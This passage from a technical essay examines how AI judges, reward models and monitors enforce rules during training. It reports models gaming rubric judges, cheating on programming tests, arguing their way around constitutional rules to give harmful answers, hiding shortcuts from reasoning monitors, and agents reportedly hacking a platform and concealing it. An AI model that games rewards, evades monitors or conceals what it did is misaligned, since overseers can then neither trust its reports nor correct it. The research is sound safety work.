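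The objection is convincing for rules about style, but less so for the melatonin case. The summary of Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning doesn't mention another rule that would permit medical advice to a parent. In a similar case with GPT-OSS-120B, the AI tells a woman who feels "buzzed" to take the wheel from her husband, who is driving and much drunker. Given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, the judge reasoned at length that she might be over the legal limit too, and found a violation. Given the full set of rules, it dismissed that rule in a few words because the response was "encouraging safe behavior".

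These examples look more like hurried reading than careful interpretation of the whole document. Gemma-4-31B, another of the judges, wrote an average of about 1,600 tokens of reasoning when it judged a full set of rules, or about 28 tokens per rule. A token is a little shorter than a word.

If the judges were mainly resolving conflicts between rules, telling them which rules take priority should make them more consistent. Liao and colleagues repeated the test with the Model Spec's five levels stated in the prompt. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for the sixth. They then counted only missed violations of top-level (root) rules, plus overall verdicts of a violation that no separate verdict supported. Every judge was still inconsistent in at least 20% of scenarios.

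### Making the judge consistent

The easiest remedy for inconsistent verdicts is a better prompt. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked a plain question about the whole set of rules, the second encouraged the judge to consider every rule in turn, and the third forced it to write a verdict on each one. The table shows the share of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts under each prompt.

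| Judge | Plain | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

The forced list helped three judges and made two worse. Encouragement did no measurable harm but made no significant difference for three of the six judges. A developer would have to test each prompt on the judge it is meant for.

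Training the judge had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the most severe of its original verdicts on single rules. On new scenarios, its inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed the judge's overall verdict in 36.4% of scenarios but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. The judge's reasoning also became longer.

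They chose to train the overall verdicts to match the single-rule ones, and they stress that the reverse would have been equally valid. In the melatonin case, the training they chose would teach the judge to find a violation in both settings, and the reverse would teach it to find none in either. Both judges would be perfectly consistent, but someone would still have to decide whether the parent should have received that answer.

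The same training went wrong with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It became much more consistent, but it answered "yes" to almost every question about the full set. This earns the reward easily because at least one of the 57 separate verdicts is often a violation, which makes "yes" the consistent answer. Such a guard would block nearly everything, and a model trained on its overall verdicts would learn little, since almost every answer would get the same score.

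Developers can also leave the judge alone and rewrite the rules. He and colleagues had one model propose new wordings and another judge them under the 12 legal strategies, keeping the wordings that produced the least disagreement. In general form, they look for the ruleset

$$C^* = \arg\min_C \Bigl[\max_s D_C(s) + \lambda\,\Omega(C)\Bigr]$$

where $D_C(s)$ is the disagreement over scenario $s$, and $\Omega(C)$ is a penalty for undesirable changes, such as straying too far from the original text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts. In their experiments they minimized average disagreement, which is easier to compute than the worst case.

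Small edits to the rules greatly reduced disagreement among judges. Average disagreement over "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" was 0.413 on 5,000 conversations. It fell to 0.033 when the rule instead required the response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Another rule originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version says that it must not "promote or condone" them. This solves the problem of the soup recipe, which neither opposes nor promotes torture, but it also allows a response to describe torture with complete indifference. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that judges who agree may still have misunderstood what the rule's author wanted.

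Liao and colleagues built a program, RuleForge, that extends this method to all 57 rules. One model revises the rules, while another invents scenarios on which judges are likely to disagree. The program penalizes revisions that depart from the rules' original intent. They ran it ten times and kept the two highest-scoring rulesets. These made the Gemma judge consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of the scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent in 4.0% of those where it had been consistent.

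Both new rulesets specify which rules take priority in a conflict, but the order differs. One puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second, while the other puts the safety and legal rules above everything else. Both received an intent penalty of zero, and Liao and colleagues consider both valid readings of the original, unranked list. They recommend that people check any ruleset the program writes and that its designers choose the ranking themselves.

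RuleForge tunes the arbiter by changing the judge's instructions to improve a score. Suppose a user explicitly asks for help with a fraud, and the model provides it. A judge that applied the first ruleset literally could pass the answer because that ruleset puts the user's instructions first, while a judge using the second would find a violation. A developer who compared the two only on consistency could pick the first without noticing that user requests now override its safety rules.

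## Training a model on the arbiter's verdicts

Training a model on an arbiter's verdicts can weaken a constraint even if nobody changes the arbiter or its rules. Every arbiter makes mistakes, and training favours any answer that scores well, including those scored well by mistake.

### The best of 1,000 answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and a program keeps the one with the highest verdict. Each verdict $\hat v$ is the answer's true value $v$ plus an error $e$:

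$$\hat v = v + e$$

Suppose the values and errors are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 draws from this distribution is about 3.24 on average. Each verdict is the sum of a value and an error, so verdicts have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 verdicts is on average about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that, which gives the winning answer a true value of about 2.3.

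Picking by verdict still helped, since a random answer has an average value of 0. But the chosen answer's value is only half its score, and a perfect judge would have picked an answer with a value of 3.24.

For normally distributed values and errors that both average zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \hat v] = \hat v \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

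If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score about 7.2 but be worth only about 1.4, a fifth of its score. More selection would still help, because under this rule a higher verdict always means a higher expected value.

### Errors with heavy tails

The rule fails if the judge occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Such errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom produces a value above 10 about once in 1,000 draws, while a standard normal distribution practically never does. The table keeps the true values normal and compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones.

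| Answers to choose from | Winning verdict, normal errors | True value | Winning verdict, heavy-tailed errors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

When the arbiter's errors are heavy-tailed, the answer with the highest verdict out of a million is barely better than a random pick. A verdict of 140 almost certainly comes from a huge error, and the error is unrelated to the answer's quality.

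*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a system that accepts only answers whose verdict exceeds a threshold. If the verdicts' errors are independent of the answers' true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted answers falls back to the average for all answers. If the errors' tails are instead light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted answers grows without limit.

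The drift penalty in RLHF may not prevent this. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting model, which is zero when the two behave identically. If the starting model's verdicts follow a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50. Suppose instead that the starting model gives an answer with a verdict of 10,000 once in a million tries. A model that learns to give that answer once in a thousand tries also raises its average verdict by about 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove that when verdicts are heavy-tailed, some model can get an arbitrarily high average verdict with an arbitrarily small divergence.

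Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for sequences of tokens that one of the reward models would overrate. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and the starting model was so unlikely to produce it that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 units of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two reward models, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value, which their favourable result requires.

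An arbiter that can only answer yes or no can't give an extreme verdict. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for this reason. But bounded verdicts can still be consistently biased, and a model trained on them can learn that bias.

### Meeting the measured limit and breaking the real one

The same calculation applies to the cost models of Safe RLHF and similar methods. Suppose a model's answers have true costs that average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost model adds a standard normal error. The developers set a limit of 0 and select for low measured cost until the answers score 0. The measured cost has then fallen by 4, but the true cost has fallen by only half as much, to an average of 2. To bring the average true cost down to 0, the developers would have to set the limit at −4, which they could work out only if they knew how large the errors were.

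Training for reward makes this worse, because it steers the model towards harmful answers that the cost model scores too low. In the earlier example with two behaviours, A earned 10 at a cost of 4, B earned 4 at no cost, and the average cost could not exceed 1. Add a behaviour C, which earns 9 and truly costs 4, but which the cost model scores at 0. The highest reward within the limit now comes from choosing A a quarter of the time and C the rest. The average reward rises from 5.5 to 9.25 and the measured cost stays at the limit of 1, but the true cost rises to 4.

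The multiplier doesn't reveal the problem. It settles at 0.25, where A and C have equal weighted scores, compared with 1.5 before. A developer watching it would conclude that meeting the limit now required little sacrifice. A test on new prompts wouldn't reveal the problem either if it used the same cost model.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the standard experiment on overoptimization, which is optimizing a proxy so hard that the true objective gets worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

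They let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed one formula when they picked the best of $n$ answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the benefit of early optimization and $\beta$ determines how soon the benefit runs out. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising for much longer, so a developer who sees only the proxy gets no signal to stop.

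The first formula, chosen using data on up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under the rule above the true value would keep rising with the verdict. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the proxy's failure to answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may learn to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps.

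Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. A larger language model didn't overoptimize more than a smaller one. However, the researchers tried only two sizes and warned that models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might not follow this pattern. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

How far developers can safely go depends on how much the proxy has learned from people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

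$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization can't add to the achievable gain and risks reducing it. More data helps very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 only doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by 41%. The formula fitted closely in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

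### Rubrics and judge models

Those experiments used reward models that give each answer a single score. Many developers now base the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one, much like the propositions in rule-based rewards. A rubric makes the goal easier to inspect, but models overoptimize it too.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, they graded the model on a separate set of medical questions with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose verdicts were not used in training.

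Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak, but the reward on the rubrics used in training stayed near its maximum.

The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can also be wrong, so the size of the gap between the two judges' scores means little. The change in direction of its scores is better evidence, because if it were simply harsher by a fixed amount, its scores would have been lower but kept rising with the other judge's. Its errors could still have changed as the trained model's style changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found that they had become more uniform and template-like.

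A model can exploit a fixed rubric by learning which flawed answers the judge accepts. Criteria such as "well-organized" appear in the rubrics for many questions, so if the judge accepts any answer that opens with a tidy bulleted summary, the model can learn to use that opening for all of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a judge's error into random noise and bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. A model has little to learn from noise, which differs from one answer to the next, but bias recurs, so training can reinforce it thousands of times.

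A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers is what counts, because optimization concentrates there. A judge could be right about 95% of ordinary answers and still be wrong about most of the answers a trained model produces. The judges tested by Liao and colleagues were also more lenient when they saw a whole constitution at once, a bias that a model trained on such a judge could exploit from the start of training.

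As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. In the science run, this reduced the fall only from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defective criteria and repairs them before training begins, which could be combined with random omission.

### A model rewarded for breaking its constitution

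A judge's errors reward violations by accident. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately rewarded violations to test whether earlier training on a constitution would protect a model.

The experiment began with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, and a constitution of five rules. Three were serious: avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America, were included because the original model had neither preference, which made it easy to measure whether the training had worked.

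The model trained first on synthetic documents that described an assistant following the rules, then on example answers that complied with them. The last stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the model's answers against the constitution. The trained model almost always stated the required preferences, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the original.

The researchers then reversed the incentive for harmful requests that they had disguised by rewriting them as a different kind of task. They rewarded the model for answering these helpfully, but it still lost reward for answering undisguised harmful requests. They tested the model on disguised requests that had not appeared in training.

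Before this second round of training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of the disguised requests. After 60 steps, it gave them to 82%, while the models trained on the constitution gave them to 60%. By 120 steps those models had roughly caught up with the original, so training on the constitution had slowed the change but not prevented it.

In another version, the constitution judge stayed in use and supplied the reward on some of the other prompts, while the disguised requests were still rewarded for helpfulness. The rise in harmful answers was slower again, but they still reached 65% by 120 steps. A judge's verdicts directly shape behaviour only on the prompts it judges. The disguise made it easy for the model to distinguish those prompts from the ones that rewarded breaking the rules, so it could get high reward on both.

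Khursheed and colleagues also trained a model on a constitution without the rule against harm, and its decline slowed about as much as with the rule. The slower rise must therefore have come from something else about the extra training that made the models slower to change.

The constitution-trained models appeared to retain their rules but apply them too narrowly to cover whatever the reward favoured. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Reminding the trained models of their constitution, either in the developer's instructions or at the start of their reasoning, didn't bring refusals back to anywhere near their earlier level.

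Giving reasons for the rules made little difference. The researchers compared a constitution that only listed the rules, one that said the model must follow them because they had been assigned to it, and one that derived the other rules from American interests. The resulting models became about equally harmful and argued around the rules about equally often.

Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that the reward in this experiment was contrived. The disguise appeared in half of each training batch, and the reward for harmful answers was explicit. An accidental error in a judge would usually be rarer and less consistent. They also used only one modestly sized model and trained it only once on each constitution.

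A second experiment was closer to what might happen by accident. The researchers trained the models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, for example by exploiting the tests. They then measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, despite their rule against gaming evaluations. Cheating did not fall when about a quarter of each training step consisted of questions graded by the constitution judge. Those questions were single-turn conversations, and whatever the models learned from them did not carry over to long programming tasks.

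Some effects of the earlier training lasted. On simple written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training on disguised requests, the original model lied more often on a test of honesty, while the constitution-trained models' rate of lying barely rose. The damage was greatest in the behaviour that the new reward targeted, which is where a constraint is most needed.

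By the counterfactual test, the latest reward governed most of what these models did on the disguised requests. The constitution judge had been the arbiter during the first round of training, but afterward only the habits it had trained into the models remained, and a new reward could change them. By contrast, a shield or guard model that stays in place after training would still check a changed model's answers.

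### Keeping a monitor out of training

Khursheed and colleagues could see the models arguing around their rules because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers had deliberately avoided rewarding or penalizing that reasoning during reinforcement learning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

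A monitor's verdict becomes ambiguous once it affects the model's reward. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning raises 90 alarms. Developers then train the model with a penalty for alarms, and the number falls to 30. The model may now take 33 shortcuts and mention 30 of them, or it may still take 100 and mention only 30. The monitor raises 30 alarms either way, and training rewards both equally.

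Earlier experiments at OpenAI had found the same problem. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks far more accurately than one that saw only its actions. But when training put direct pressure on the reasoning, models learned to hide their intent and kept cheating.

Developers can avoid this by keeping some monitors out of training. They read these monitors' verdicts but never use them as a reward, a penalty or a filter on the training data. The model then gets no direct benefit from fooling these monitors, and their verdicts remain useful as a measurement. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge this way, and without it they would have had no sign that quality peaked around step 240.

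Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training means that developers can't use them to improve the model directly. In the example above, the monitor identifies 90 shortcuts that developers must leave unpenalized. In the OpenAI experiments, light training against the monitor made agents more capable and better aligned, but hiding became a problem as the pressure increased. Developers can't easily tell when training has reached that point, because the model may be learning to fool the monitor they would use to check.

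Developers can still act on the monitor's findings by fixing the cause of the behavior. If the monitor shows that a model passes programming tests by editing them, they can make the tests read-only and train again. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more systematic way to do this, by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Even this uses the monitor for selection to some extent. If Yang and colleagues had released the version the stronger judge scored highest, they would have chosen among 30 versions, one for every 20 steps. Some of that version's lead would be luck, as with the best of 1,000 answers, so its score would be slightly too high. But choosing once among 30 versions applies much weaker pressure than rewarding thousands of answers at every step. A developer who repeats the cycle hundreds of times, repairing and retraining until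 the alarms stop, gets closer to training on the monitor.

A separate monitor also has to catch mistakes that the training judge misses. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge for the same amount of text. A cheaper monitor with the same blind spots as the training judge would have missed the same mistakes.

A monitor that is kept out of training may still stop working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining helps models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what their reasoning shows. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning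 as they become more intelligent. A developer who never penalizes the reasoning removes only one cause of that decline.

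## Ways to protect a constraint from the arbiter's tuning

Developers can protect a constraint by putting it where tuning the arbiter doesn't change it, much as they protect a measurement by keeping a monitor out of training. The delivery robot's constraint was a weight that its engineers could lower a little each month. Other designs replace such a weight with a proof, a ranking, a certified limit or a person.

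### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture as a safe way to test complex new controllers on machines that can do serious damage, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A simple safety controller can stop the machine or keep it stable. The arbiter is the decision module that chooses between the two.

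*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching condition in terms of recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the system within its safety limits indefinitely. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller before the system leaves these states, with a margin for how much could change before the next check.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 4 metres per second. Its safety controller brakes at 2 m/s², and the decision module checks the distance every half second. Braking from 4 m/s takes 4 metres. But if the module waits for the next check, the high-performance controller could accelerate to 4.5 m/s and cover 2.1 metres. Braking would then take another 5.1 metres. The module therefore switches to the safety controller when the wall is less than 7.2 metres away.

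Engineers set the switching distance from the robot's speed and brakes, not from delivery times or complaints, so they can retrain the high-performance controller as often as they like without changing it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that focuses most of the verification on the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic, so that engineers can certify systems whose main controller they can't verify. The trusted part can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

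Like a shield, this design needs a reliable model of the environment. On a wet floor where the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 8 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so a switch at 7.2 metres comes too late. If engineers assumed that every floor is wet, the switch would move to about 12 metres, and the safety controller would take over much too early on dry floors.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this drawback. They use several safety controllers and work out the safe region from the robot's circumstances while it is running. Their robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when its main controller was a program trained by imitation.

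*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need to prove the safety controller correct in advance. The system checks the safety controller's plan while the machine runs, and if a new plan fails the check, it follows the last one that passed. This allows even a neural network to serve as the safety controller. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented any collision.

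A proof covers only the faults that its writers considered. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine from faults in the complex controller, but not from a safety controller or decision module that fails to run correctly. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that protecting each component separately isn't enough either, because components interact. If two of the robots above drove straight at each other, each would switch at a gap of 7.2 metres, but they would need 8 metres between them to stop. The paper therefore gives each component a contract that states what it guarantees as long as the others keep theirs.

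*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that the switching rule also has to suit the particular system. For a braking robot, most of the rule comes from physics. Nobody has an equally reliable model of what people will do with a chatbot's answers, so verified switching is better suited to limited actions, such as steering a vehicle or spending from a budget, than to conversation.

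Commercial pressure can still affect the assumptions behind the proof. An engineer who wants faster deliveries has no weight to lower but could raise the assumed braking rate from 2 to 3 m/s². The switching distance would fall from 7.2 to 5.5 metres, and the proof would still be valid, but only under the new assumption.

### Safety first, reward second

A dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. Lexicographic reinforcement learning ranks objectives the same way. With safety first, the agent finds the policies with the lowest risk and picks the one with the highest reward among them:

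$$\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_\pi \text{Risk}(\pi), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J_R(\pi)$$

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops algorithms for problems with ranked objectives, proves that these algorithms converge to policies that respect the ranking, and uses them to impose safety constraints.

Suppose option A has an accident risk of 0.001 and a reward of 5, while option B has a risk of 0.002 and a reward of 50. Strict priority on risk picks A, and would still pick it if B's reward rose to 50 million. An arbiter that scores each option as reward minus a weight times risk would need a weight above 45,000 to pick A, and that threshold would rise with B's reward. Strict priority therefore protects the constraint from changes in the reward, whether they come from a more capable agent or a change of units.

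The drawback is that strict order accepts any loss of reward for the tiniest gain in safety, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) makes explicit. A delivery robot under strict order might therefore never leave the depot. Reward matters only when two options are exactly equally safe, which rarely happens if a program estimates risk from data. An option with a risk of 0.000999 and no reward would beat A.

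Designers therefore often add a tolerance, or slack, which is the amount by which an option may be worse than the best one. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible one. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.001 makes any option with a risk of up to 0.002 acceptable, and the agent picks B for its higher reward.

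By raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.001, the designer accepts one extra accident per 1,000 trips, on average, in return for 45 more units of reward on each trip. But the tolerance doesn't depend on the size of that gain, so the agent would accept the same extra risk if B's reward were only 5.01.

*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) states that the tolerance controls the trade-off between its two objectives. Its algorithm enforces their ranking with a Lagrangian method, related to the multiplier that holds average cost to a limit. The paper ranks the ordinary task first and robustness second, on the grounds that robustness is important "but not at any price". The technique protects whichever objective the designer ranks first, which may not be safety.

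A ranking can't correct a bad estimate of risk, either. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* warns that one approach depends on learning the true value of every action, which nobody can guarantee. If the agent's estimate for B were 0.0005 instead of 0.002, an agent following the strict order would pick B as the safer choice.

Companies also write priorities in ordinary language. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the draft puts safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy. Users and operators can't override its red lines, which include a ban on helping with cyberattacks, and any subagent has to work within limits at least as strict as those of the model that delegated the task.

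The code also puts human control above finishing a task. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's models may never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that breaks a rule to complete a task has therefore failed. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said such safeguards were urgently needed after roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

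Suleyman also said that Microsoft would use the code to train its models. If that training uses rewards, someone will have to turn the ranking into scores, and an obvious way of doing so would reward cheating. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for finishing a task within the rules and 0 for any failure, including a violation. A model that can't finish within the rules then gets 0 whether it gives up or is caught breaking them. If breaking them would let it finish and the judge misses one violation in ten, it averages 0.1 points by cheating.

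The ranking holds only if a violation scores lower, on average, than an honest failure. A penalty of more than 0.11 points for each detected violation would be enough here, but if the judge missed half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 1 point. Training therefore turns even a strict ranking into a weight, and the right weight depends on the judge's mistakes.

### A limit that the optimizer can't change

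Developers can also let software tune the arbiter freely within a limit that the software can't change. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guard made from a general-purpose language model. The software tunes the guard by rewriting its instructions, which specify what to block and what to allow.

For a set of instructions $p$, let $R(p)$ be the share of attacks that the guard misses and $U(p)$ the share of harmless requests that it allows. The optimizer looks for

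$$\max_p U(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(p) \le \alpha$$

where the user chooses the limit $\alpha$. The automatic search discussed earlier, which tuned a guard on a weighted score, could trade missed attacks for other benefits. This one can't make that trade beyond $\alpha$.

Nobody can measure $R(p)$ directly because it includes attacks that haven't happened yet. So the researchers calculate an upper bound from attacks held back from the search, much as Chittepu and colleagues did for average cost. They set the method so that, with at least 90% probability, every version it certifies meets the limit on new requests of the same kind.

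The simpler procedure, CPS, writes 20 versions of the instructions and tests them all. If 20 unsafe versions each had an independent 10% chance of passing by accident, at least one would pass 88% of the time. CPS therefore limits each unsafe version's chance of passing to 0.5%, which keeps the chance that any of them passes at or below 10%. Among the versions that pass, it picks the one that allowed the most harmless requests in the test. If none passes, it returns nothing.

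The stricter test makes the number of examples important. With a limit of 10%, a version tested on the 903 test attacks in one of the researchers' datasets can miss about 67 (7.4%) and still pass. With the 149 test attacks in a smaller dataset, it can miss only 5 (3.4%). A guard that is safe enough may therefore fail certification because its developers have too little data.

The other procedure, CRISP, uses the test results to guide further rewriting. Normally this would make the test less reliable, much as training on a monitor's verdicts makes the monitor less reliable. CRISP limits this effect by releasing very little information. If the held-back attacks confirm the bound calculated from the training data, CRISP reports only that to the search. Otherwise, it reports a rounded miss rate and counts a failed check. The search must stop after a fixed number of failed checks.

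The researchers tested both procedures against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI reads. CPS could not certify any version in 4 of the 12 settings, while CRISP certified one in all 12. The table shows results on one collection of attacks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the guard. GEPA and ProTeGi are ordinary optimizers that maximize average accuracy.

| Instructions | Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless requests allowed |
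|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | None | 38% | 93% |
| GEPA | None | 40% | 95% |
| ProTeGi | None | 15% | 78% |
| CRISP | 30% | 18% | 89% |
| CRISP | 20% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP | 10% | 1% | 78% |

GEPA left the guard slightly more permissive, though the change is small enough to be chance. With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, GEPA cut missed attacks from 60% to 33%, so ordinary tuning doesn't always weaken a constraint, but its objective allows it to. CRISP's versions stayed within their limits, and the strictest one allowed as many harmless requests as ProTeGi's while missing far fewer attacks.

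One successful test can't show that a guarantee holds 90% of the time, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random divisions of the data, with GPT-4o-mini as the guard. With a limit of 20% on missed attacks, CRISP certified a version 49 times, and all 49 met the limit on fresh examples. They missed 9% of attacks on average. The bound is evidently cautious, so the certified versions probably block some harmless requests.

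These limits are still loose for serious dangers, since a guard that misses 10% of attacks offers little protection against someone building a weapon. Certifying a limit of 0.1% with CPS's 20 versions would take about 5,300 test attacks and a version that missed none of them.

The guarantee also depends on whether the test attacks resemble real ones. Suppose a guard misses 5% of obvious attacks and 40% of subtle ones. If 10% of the test attacks are subtle, it misses 8.5% overall and could pass a 10% limit with enough data. If half of the real attacks are subtle, it misses 22.5%. Jawad and colleagues warn that the certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt, and that a change in the attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate it.

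One test of CRISP examined one kind of persistence by letting an attacker try up to 100 variations of each attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, at most 7% of attacks got past CRISP's strictest version, while a version produced by an ordinary optimizer let through 80% within 40 tries. These results are encouraging, but the test used only 30 attacks, and the strictest version allowed just 58% of harmless requests.

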